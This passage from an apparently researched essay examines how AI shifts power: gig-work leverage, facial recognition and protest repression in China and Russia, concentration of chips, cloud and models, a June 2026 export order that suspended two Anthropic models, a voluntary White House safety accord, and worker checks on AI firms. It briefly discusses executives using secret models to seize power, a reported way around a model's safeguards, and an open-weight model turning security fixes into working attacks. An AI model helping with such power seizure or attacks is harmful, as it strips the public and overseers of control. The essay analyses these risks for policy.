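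Even a country that adopts the rules may find them hard to apply. Many food-delivery riders in Germany work for subcontractors, so a presumption that they are employees may not make the platform their employer. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support banning subcontracting in the industry. The directive mainly addresses the platforms' information advantage and workers' legal status. It doesn't limit how many drivers a platform can recruit, and the number recruited seems to have been the larger problem for the drivers in Binns and colleagues' study.

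### From the workplace to politics

Gradual disempowerment also requires that people who matter less to employers come to matter less to governments. The most relevant evidence is about unions, not AI. James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson (2018) studied American "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers benefit from a union contract without paying for it. They compared neighboring counties across state borders and found that the laws reduced turnout in presidential elections by 2 to 3 percentage points and the Democratic share of the vote by 3.5 points. So weaker bargaining at work can reduce workers' political influence, probably because unions also fund campaigns and persuade people to vote. But the effect is modest, and the people in those counties could still vote.

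Gig workers have also had some political success despite having very little leverage over the platforms. Legislators and judges could help them without needing anything from them as drivers. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool that collected data on 76,625 American rides from 45 drivers. Customers paid $24.71 on average, of which drivers received $13.60 in base pay, plus $2.82 in tips. Organizers used the data to campaign for a bill in Colorado, which now requires apps to show drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride. Drivers also won a Supreme Court case in Britain in 2021 and the directive in the EU.

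The results have been much weaker in practice. The British court upheld a ruling that waiting for passengers is working time, but Uber still does not pay for it. Most EU governments have not put the directive into effect. Workers who can replace a lost day's pay and afford a lawyer are better able to enforce a law, so weak leverage at work may limit what workers gain from political victories.

The safety argument assumes that governments will no longer depend on people's work and taxes, which would take a much larger change than this. The 1.5 million missing jobs are less than 1% of all American jobs, and the U.S. government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on individuals, mainly on their pay. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the government would need its citizens about as much as before. The current evidence therefore supports the claim that workers in some jobs have lost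 leverage, but not that people in general have started to lose political influence.

Evidence about drivers and call center agents is even less relevant to coups, since a ruler who wants to arrest the opposition needs soldiers and officials. Evidence from public agencies would be more relevant. Software that divides a case into small tasks and reports slow work could prevent an official from recognizing an unlawful order or quietly delaying it. Researchers could compare agencies with and without such software to see how often their staff question or refuse improper instructions.

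## Whether surveillance makes rulers harder to remove

Facial recognition can lead police to arrest the wrong man, and the same cameras and software can help them find everyone who attended a protest. Fairness researchers have mostly studied mistaken arrests, while the identification of protesters is closer to what safety researchers fear. If power links the two fields, the link should be easiest to find in surveillance.

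### What patents show about computer vision

Kalluri, who proposed asking how AI shifts power, later studied how research on computer vision (software that interprets images) is used. With Abeba Birhane and other colleagues, Kalluri examined more than 19,000 papers from one of the field's main conferences between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025).

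The researchers read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extract data about people. They classified the rest with a program that searched for words they associated with surveillance, as 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings* reported about an earlier version of the study. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, but the conference also grew a lot, so this count alone doesn't show that surveillance took up a larger share of the field. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists the United States, China and Britain as the leading sources of such research, and Microsoft as the top institution.

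"Extracting data about people" covers much more than spying, including the pedestrian detection that self-driving cars need to avoid killing people. One of Kalluri's co-authors, Luca Soldaini, told 404 Media that even this can turn into surveillance, since police have requested footage from such cars. A narrower count by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, included only algorithms that could monitor individuals or groups, such as facial recognition. CSET noted that even these often have harmless uses, like tagging friends in photos.

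A patent that cites a paper shows that someone saw a use for related ideas and thought it worth protecting. It doesn't show that anyone built the product, that a police force bought it, or that it worked. Police can also use software that nobody patented. The study is therefore good evidence that the field mostly makes people easier to analyze, but weak evidence about who gained power-over whom. Government purchasing records are better evidence of that.

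### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether Chinese security agencies buy facial recognition because of unrest, and whether the technology then prevents more unrest. They took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020 and compared them with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and makers of facial recognition.

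Unrest led local security agencies to buy more facial recognition. When a prefecture (an area usually centered on a city) had one standard deviation more unrest, its agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more in the next quarter. Some other local change might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. But this method divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 divisions was 0.24, so the higher figures probably overstate the effect.

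It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most unrest buy the most software, which can make it look useless or even harmful. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually brings unrest and asked whether it had less effect where the local government already owned more of the technology.

| One standard deviation more of | Reduction in the effect of unrest-prone weather |
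|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | About a quarter |
| Police facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras | More than half |
| Cameras alone | No clear reduction |
| Facial-recognition firms' products for non-police agencies | No clear reduction |

For example, if a stormy quarter would normally add eight incidents, it would add about six where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about three where they had one standard deviation more of the combination.

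The first of these estimates is borderline significant in the simplest analysis but clearer after adjusting for population. A bigger weakness is that only the weather was random, not the purchases, so a prefecture that bought a lot of facial recognition might also have jailed more organizers. The result for non-police agencies makes it less likely that general differences in local government explain the finding, and adjusting for police hiring hardly changed the estimate, but neither check rules out other forms of repression.

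*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, found a similar pattern with different data. It used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in China and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone reduced protest only within about 200 meters, and some protests may have moved a few streets away. So the self-restraint Foucault expected of people being watched seems to explain little of the overall decline. The paper argues that identification matters more because it lets police find organizers before a protest grows, although the city-level results are correlations.

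The finding closest to the safety argument is that police departments hired significantly fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. A ruler with this technology needs slightly fewer people who could refuse an order to break up a crowd. But the departments still needed the officers they had, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

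### Exports to other governments

Chinese companies that won security contracts after local unrest produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. So while Kalluri's study traces how research leads to surveillance products, governments' demand for surveillance also pays for new technology.

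Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the country was roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy from China that year. This estimate is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

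The study also has the most direct evidence on whether surveillance keeps rulers in place. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The sample is too small to settle much, because a split this uneven would occur almost one time in five even if the purchases made no difference.

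Elections also got worse in the countries that bought more, but this doesn't show that the software caused the decline. Beraja and colleagues think a government trying to tighten its control may buy surveillance and undermine elections at the same time. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern. Elections worsened similarly in countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, though that estimate is less certain.

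Even if surveillance prevents protests, it may not keep a ruler in power. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. Street cameras do little to stop a disloyal general, although a ruler can also monitor the general's messages.

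### False matches in democracies

The best-documented harm in democracies is to people whom software mistakes for someone else. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes a man arrested for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's, although he told police he had been more than 300 miles away. His is one of over a dozen wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in recent years. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that U.S. Marshals arrested a woman at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million.

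These are only the cases that became public, so they can't show how often mistakes happen or how disproportionately mistakes affect minorities. The cases also provide little evidence of growing political control. The police were looking for suspects in ordinary crimes, and the people they arrested could sue. False accusations can even weaken a government, as they did in the Dutch benefit fraud scandal.

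The connection is closer in Russia, where the state uses similar technology to single out a vulnerable group and to suppress opposition. According to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Still holding on amidst growing digital repression*, the authorities use biometric systems to identify protesters and require migrant workers in the Moscow region to use biometric location tags. But Russia was already an autocracy, so the example doesn't show that unfair surveillance of migrants leads a democracy toward dictatorship.

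### When a more accurate system gives police more control

Making facial recognition fairer can also make it more useful for repression. Suppose 1,000 people attend a banned protest, half of them from a minority. The software correctly names 90% of the majority protesters but only 60% of the minority ones, and gives the wrong name for everyone else. Police then have the names of 750 protesters and 250 people who were not there. If the developers raise accuracy for the minority to 90%, the number of wrong names falls to 100. This spares 150 innocent people and makes the software equally accurate for both groups, but it also lets police find 150 more protesters.

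Whether this is a bad trade depends on what the police are allowed to do with the names. Better accuracy mostly protects innocent people if the police need evidence of a violent crime before they can identify anyone. But if they can arrest everyone who attended, it increases their power-over the whole crowd.

The error rate of live facial recognition (LFR) reveals little about who controls it. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 on LFR and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That is an excellent error rate, but it doesn't show who chooses the people on the watchlist. In a separate trial in Croydon, in south London, the Metropolitan Police made 173 arrests while over 470,000 people passed the cameras, about one for every 2,700 people. According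 to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), the force plans to install cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

Accuracy doesn't always help a ruler, though. Experts told The Moscow Times (2023) that Russia's system, officially meant to fight crime, had been more effective at finding anti-war activists and draft dodgers. They also said the authorities keep surveillance-related arrests unpredictable to frighten people. A wrongful arrest can frighten people as much as a correct one, so some governments have little reason to fix errors. The Chinese evidence suggests that identifying particular people does more to prevent protest than a general fear of cameras, which would make accurate surveillance more dangerous on balance.

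### How language models change the cost of watching

For a long time, the main limit on surveillance was that somebody had to look at what was collected. The ACLU (2019), an American civil liberties group, pointed out that nobody ever watches most stored video. Language models weaken this limit because they can read messages, and many can also describe images, so officials can search both in ordinary words.

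Suppose a government intercepts 2,000 words a day from each of 10,000 people. At 250 words a minute, it would take about 167 officials working eight-hour shifts to read one day's messages. If a model costs $1 per million words, it could read them all for $20. Now suppose ten of the 10,000 people are organizing a protest, and the model flags all ten, plus 1% of everyone else by mistake. Police would get a list of about 110 names, about 100 of them wrong. The list would be nearly useless in a country where police need evidence, but where they don't, they could question all 110 people in a few days. If the model misunderstood a minority's language more often, that minority would make up more of the mistakes.

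The figures are invented, but they show how a list can be both discriminatory and useful for political control. *AI-tocracy* can't show how large this effect is, because its data end in 2020 and cover facial recognition. Reading messages cheaply adds to a ruler's power only if the government can obtain the messages and has enough police to act on them.

### Courts, bans and encryption

Courts can stop police from treating a facial recognition match as proof. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a man sue a detective who had allegedly relied on facial recognition alone to identify him as a check fraud suspect. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the lawsuit, the police department already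 had a policy of using matches only as leads, so a rule requiring independent evidence may do little unless somebody outside the department enforces it.

Courts can restrain surveillance only if the government obeys them, so they are a much better safeguard against a democracy's police than against a ruler who has already escaped other checks. *Surveillance of the population*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes a July 2023 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights that Russia had violated a lone protester's rights to privacy and free expression. The authorities had identified him through social media and cameras in the Moscow metro, then arrested him. Russia had already left the body that enforces the court's judgments, and it has continued to expand its surveillance system.

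Bans by companies have a similar weakness, because a government that one company turns away can buy from another. Of 23 American firms in the study of exports, IBM, Microsoft and Google restricted sales of the technology. Laws can cover every supplier in a country. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for kidnapping victims and preventing terrorist attacks. British police are expanding their use of the technology before Parliament has passed a specific law, though TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that the government intends to introduce one.

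Encryption makes it harder to read everyone's messages, because officials have to break into individual phones instead of collecting the text in bulk. But it doesn't hide faces in a crowd, and Russian police routinely seize and search the devices of people they detain. Çetinkaya and Lubrani (2026) found in *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* that people in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia kept protesting despite surveillance, but hid their identities and organized in smaller groups. The risk also changed who took part, depending on how much danger people would accept and how exposed they were. Researchers who only count protests can therefore miss a loss of power among the people with the most to fear.

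Cameras can also weaken officials' control. In 2020 a teenager's phone video of a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd contradicted the department's first account and helped convict the officer. But a randomized trial of police body cameras with more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C., by David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock (2019), found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. One possible reason is that police departments usually control the footage from their own cameras, whereas the teenager could publish her video without permission.

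## Whether control of compute and AI markets is concentrating, and whether to spread it

Police forces, welfare agencies and armies rarely build the AI they use. They buy it from companies that need other companies' chips and data centers. If a few suppliers control what everyone else can do with AI, they could have power over governments as well as workers. But those suppliers also have to obey governments, so a large market share does not show who is in charge.

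### Five layers of the industry

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips, and factories, mostly in Taiwan, make them. Cloud companies put the chips in data centers and rent out the computing power. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use it to train and run models, and other companies use the models to build applications, such as software that scores benefit claims. Some companies do several of these things. Google designs chips, runs data centers, trains models and sells applications.

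Economists often measure market concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share of the market. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, five equal companies give 5 × 400 = 2,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The merger guidelines that American regulators adopted in 2023 treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, including one split equally among five companies.

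The shares below are estimates from the research group Epoch AI (chips), TrendForce (fabrication), Synergy Research Group (cloud services), Menlo Ventures (models) and Similarweb (chatbots). The last column shows the result of applying the formula to these shares.

| Layer | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia over 60% of AI chips' computing power (January 2026) | At least 3,600 |
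| Fabrication | TSMC 70%, Samsung 7%, SMIC 5% of revenue (mid-2025) | About 5,000 |
| Cloud | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% of revenue (third quarter of 2025) | About 1,500 |
| Models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% of business spending (late 2025) | About 2,800 |
| Applications (chatbots only) | ChatGPT 65%, Gemini 22% of website visits (January 2026) | About 4,700 |

These figures are about a year old, in an industry that changes quickly, and they count different things. The cloud figures include ordinary websites and storage as well as AI. Menlo Ventures, whose estimate put Anthropic first, has invested in the company.

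Concentration has also moved in different directions at different layers. TSMC's share of fabrication rose from 62% to 70% in a year. ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits fell from 87% to 65% in a year, which lowered the index from about 7,600. No developer has a secure lead in models for businesses, where OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27%. But the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rose from 69% to 88%, leaving less of that market to other developers.

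The clearest long-term change is that companies own a growing share of the largest AI computers. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied 500 of them and found that companies' share of the computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities owned most of the rest. The United States had about 75% of the sample's computing power and China 15%. These national shares are rough because the data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and some owners keep their machines secret.

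### Why a market share is not control

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so its market has the maximum index of 10,000. This gives ASML a great deal of leverage over chipmakers, but governments decide which of them it can sell to. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let it ship those machines to China.

The index can also understate control because it treats companies as separate even when one influences another. Suppose the largest company in the market with shares of 50, 30 and 20 gains control of the smallest. The real split is then 70 to 30, so the index should be 4,900 + 900 = 5,800.

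Cloud companies have bought stakes in AI developers without taking them over, so it is often unclear how much control they have. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had obtained rights such as a share of revenue or a say in some decisions, and the developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it expensive for developers to switch clouds and give the investors sensitive information that their rivals lack. Two months later, Britain's competition authority decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because it did not think Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's policy since 2019 had turned into control.

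Market share matters most when customers cannot easily switch. A developer with 40% of the market has little power over a hospital that can move to a rival's model in an afternoon, but much more over one that has rebuilt its records system around the developer's model.

### The case for antitrust

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe competition among the leading AI developers as fierce, but explain why the market for models could still become more concentrated. Training a model is very expensive, while serving one more customer is cheap. If two companies each spend $1 billion on training, and one has 10 million customers while the other has 1 million, training costs the first $100 per customer and the second $1,000. The larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model. Korinek and Vipra also worry about companies that operate at several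 stages of AI production, because a cloud company with its own model has a reason to give rival developers worse terms. If AI eventually does most valuable work, they think concentration in this market could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power and wealth.

The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023), which Vipra wrote with Sarah Myers West, had already recommended a remedy, which was to separate ownership of cloud services from ownership of AI models. A company renting out computing power would then have no model of its own to favor.

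Authorities have so far been more cautious. In 2022, Nvidia gave up its $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm after the FTC sued to stop it. After finding that Google had illegally monopolized search, a judge in September 2025 barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. But he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had started to compete with search engines.

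More competition would help customers, but it would also add to the pressure on developers to rush. Competition law can also hinder caution, since an agreement among rivals to slow down closely resembles a cartel. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July 2026 to set up their own standards body. That body could spread good safety practices, or it could write rules that new competitors can't afford to follow.

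### Why some safety researchers like big data centers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that governments can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms because they can detect it, count it and withhold it, and because only a few companies make the chips. For example, a data center with 100,000 one-kilowatt chips needs 100 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 80,000 American homes. Inspectors can find a building that uses this much power and require its owner to report what it trains there.

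Data centers that inspectors can easily find are also easy to seize. If five data centers run most of a country's AI, whoever commands their guards and power supply controls most of that AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that governing compute could itself centralize power and threaten privacy.

Chips are harder to track before they reach a large data center. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes December 2026 hearings where members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it. Cases like this suggest that chips can be diverted even when the supply chain is very concentrated.

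### How close open-weight models are

The strongest evidence against concentration comes from *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model can raise the price or cut a customer off.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported in October that Kimi cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

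Most other measures show a longer delay. Epoch AI found that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026 on its overall index of capabilities, and its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and puts the delay at roughly four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

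Estimates also differ for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports that a US government center estimated the model was about eight months behind American ones, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, though it considers their models genuinely strong. Three months is therefore probably near the low end of the true gap.

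A small gap limits what a closed developer can demand from customers, because they can switch to another model, but it does not spread control evenly. Anyone can download a leading open-weight model, but running it for millions of people takes chips from the same few suppliers, and Moonshot alone decides whether to release its next model. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models. The day before the White House meeting of September 29, for instance, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. If a company's executives wanted to use a secret model to gain power, its lead over public models would matter more than the 93-day gap.

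### The order that shut down two models

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, withdraw its best products in a single evening, although antitrust arguments usually treat companies as the powerful side. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 that required it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

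The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Its account may be incomplete because it was defending its own product. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 after a review. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, notes that the Pentagon had earlier flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk, but this doesn't show that one decision led to the other.

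This is power-over in Dahl's sense, because Anthropic did something it openly disagreed with and would not otherwise have done. Its large share of business spending did not protect it. The order also fits Pettit's idea of domination quite well, since the government could act without giving detailed reasons, although it later reversed the decision. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. This is close to Lazar's requirement that people be able to understand and contest a decision.

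Foreign customers had even less say than Anthropic. Riso (2026) concludes in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* that American authorities can withdraw Europe's access to advanced AI "at a stroke". In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for clients, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

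Governments depend on AI companies too. In an article described by the Free Press Journal, Emanuele Rossi points out that states keep their legal authority and their armies but often neither develop nor own the technology they rely on. At the G7 summit in France in June, OpenAI's chief executive held separate meetings with heads of government, much as a visiting head of state would. Governments also have less reason to restrain companies they profit from. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the US government now holds shares in about forty companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

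### A voluntary accord and three bills

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed an agreement on AI safety at the White House. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The six executives were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia; the president of OpenAI; and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

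The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their models, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the steps are voluntary, and the companies were already taking some of them or had promised to. According to the text, it may make sense to turn them into law over time.

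The White House has since added deadlines. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By December 31, each company is supposed to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

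Görgen's main objection is that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that ignores them. An auditor who is hired by a company and reports to its board may catch mistakes the directors want to fix, but is much less useful against directors who want to hide something. Together, the June order and the September accord leave the companies with few binding duties and the government with wide discretion, which is a poor combination because the public can't rely on either side to restrain the other.

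Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for something stricter. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, they called for the government to set mandatory safety standards and require independent audits. Common Cause, which works on democracy, and Consumer Reports signed it, as did the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Their shared demands are an example of the common political target that could unite people worried about different harms.

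By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
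| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government can set standards and limit how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm third parties. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

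All three bills would move some control from companies to the department that lifted the June order. Whether this would reduce domination depends on details such as whether the department must publish its reasons and whether a company can challenge them quickly in court. An emergency power that starts 18 months before the standards meant to guide it needs particular care. Companies are also trying to shape the rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic has circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

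### Spreading AI or restricting it

An open-weight model would have protected European customers in June, because no government could have switched off copies running on the customers' own computers. For the same reason, no government can take such a model back from a criminal. Spreading AI therefore limits domination but may arm attackers, and restricting it has the opposite effects.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor spreading control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they contrast *nonproliferation*, which means trying to keep capable models out of most people's hands, with *resilience*, which means preparing society to withstand misuse. They expect nonproliferation to fail because any given capability keeps getting cheaper to build, so governments would need ever more intrusive controls to stop it from spreading. They also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile, because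 if everyone depends on a few models, one flaw or one captured company can affect everyone.

Resilience means placing defenses where an attack would do damage. Email providers can filter out fraudulent messages, software companies can fix flaws faster, and laboratories that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. These defenses work whichever model the attacker used, and many also work against people who don't use AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and their argument is much weaker if dangerous abilities arrive much faster than new defenses.

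The case for restricting access is strongest when a single successful misuse would be a disaster. Suppose a model can help someone make a deadly virus, one user in a million would try it, and one attempt in a hundred would succeed. If 100 million people can use the model, 100 of them try and about one succeeds. If only 10,000 vetted people can use it, the expected number of successes falls to 0.0001. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that nobody steals the model and that vetted people are no more likely than others to misuse it. But even if the expected number under restriction were a thousand times higher, it would still be about 90% lower than with open access.

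The evidence from software is more mixed. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. This supports restricting open-weight models, because anyone can download them. But the attacks worked only because of the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Firefox's developers can shorten that delay, whereas no one can protect a whole population from a new biological virus by sending out an update.

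Restricting closed models seems mostly to delay wider access to their capabilities, because open-weight models later catch up. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber skills, then when a developer gives a new model first to the people who maintain important software, they have about half a year to find and fix flaws. That may be long enough for many programs, but it is probably too short to build vaccine factories or pass a law on DNA screening. A longer delay would require limits on open-weight releases in both the United States and China, where the best open-weight models are made.

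### Compromises and what would test them

One compromise is for a developer to let universities, auditors and public agencies use its strongest model over the internet while keeping the parameters to itself. The developer can then cut off a user who tries to design a weapon, but it can also cut off a critic. Shared access therefore limits the developer's power only if users have a legal right to it and someone other than the developer hears their complaints.

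Another option is to divide control over the most dangerous capabilities. Suppose five organizations share control and any three must approve a new use. If a plotter has a 10% chance of influencing each one, independently of the others, the chance of influencing at least three is under 1%, compared with 10% if one organization decides alone. This calculation doesn't hold if one government can give orders to all five.

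Buying from several suppliers, which is also one of the safeguards against coups, has the same weakness. A European hospital that used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI could have kept working in June because the order covered only Anthropic, but a broader order would have cut off both. To be safer, the hospital would need a supplier in another country or an open-weight model on its own machines. Governments can also pay for public data centers, which would let universities and small companies train models without a large cloud company's permission, but the government would then decide who could use the centers.

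Researchers could gather evidence on how much protection open-weight models offer by asking Anthropic's customers what they did during the 18-day shutdown in June. If many switched to an open-weight model quickly and cheaply, that would support the case for spreading AI as a check on governments and companies. If nearly all moved to another American company or waited, open-weight models gave them little independence.

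Evidence about attacks would have to be gathered separately for each capability. The case for resilience would be stronger if serious hacking did not increase after open-weight models reached a level that closed models had reached months earlier, or if defenders used the same models to fix flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. The case for restriction would be stronger if investigators traced attacks to open-weight models that had given help that closed models refuse to give, especially in biology. It would be weaker if the officials or executives who controlled access often used that power against rivals and critics. The better policy could easily differ by field, with open release for translation and most programming and tight restrictions for designing viruses.

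## Whether workers and employees can check those who control AI

If executives misuse an unreleased model, the employees who build and run it may know enough to stop them, while regulators and rivals may not. *Countervailing power* is organized power that limits a stronger party, such as the power of a union against an employer. It usually requires members who are hard to replace, who act together, and whose action would hurt the stronger party more than giving in would.

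Suppose dropping a military contract would cost a company $10 million, and replacing an engineer costs $500,000. If five engineers quit in protest, replacing them costs $2.5 million, so the company can afford to keep the contract. If 40 quit, replacing them costs $20 million, so dropping the contract is cheaper. But if AI lets the company replace an engineer for $50,000, even 100 resignations would cost it only $5 million, which is less than it would lose by dropping the contract.

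Four groups might check the people who control AI, and they meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Group | Hard to replace? | Able to act together? | Main cost they can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Leading researchers are | Yes, though few have a union | Delays and departures to rivals |
| Data workers | Rarely | With difficulty, across many contractors and countries | Lawsuits and bad publicity |
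| Workers managed or replaced by AI | Depends on how well AI does the job | Best where they already have a union | Stopped production |
| People whose data train models | Not individually | With difficulty | Worse data, or none |

### Google's protests in 2018 and 2026

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyze drone footage, under a program called Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract and published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. This is good evidence that staff can change a company's policy. The employees had less effect on the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

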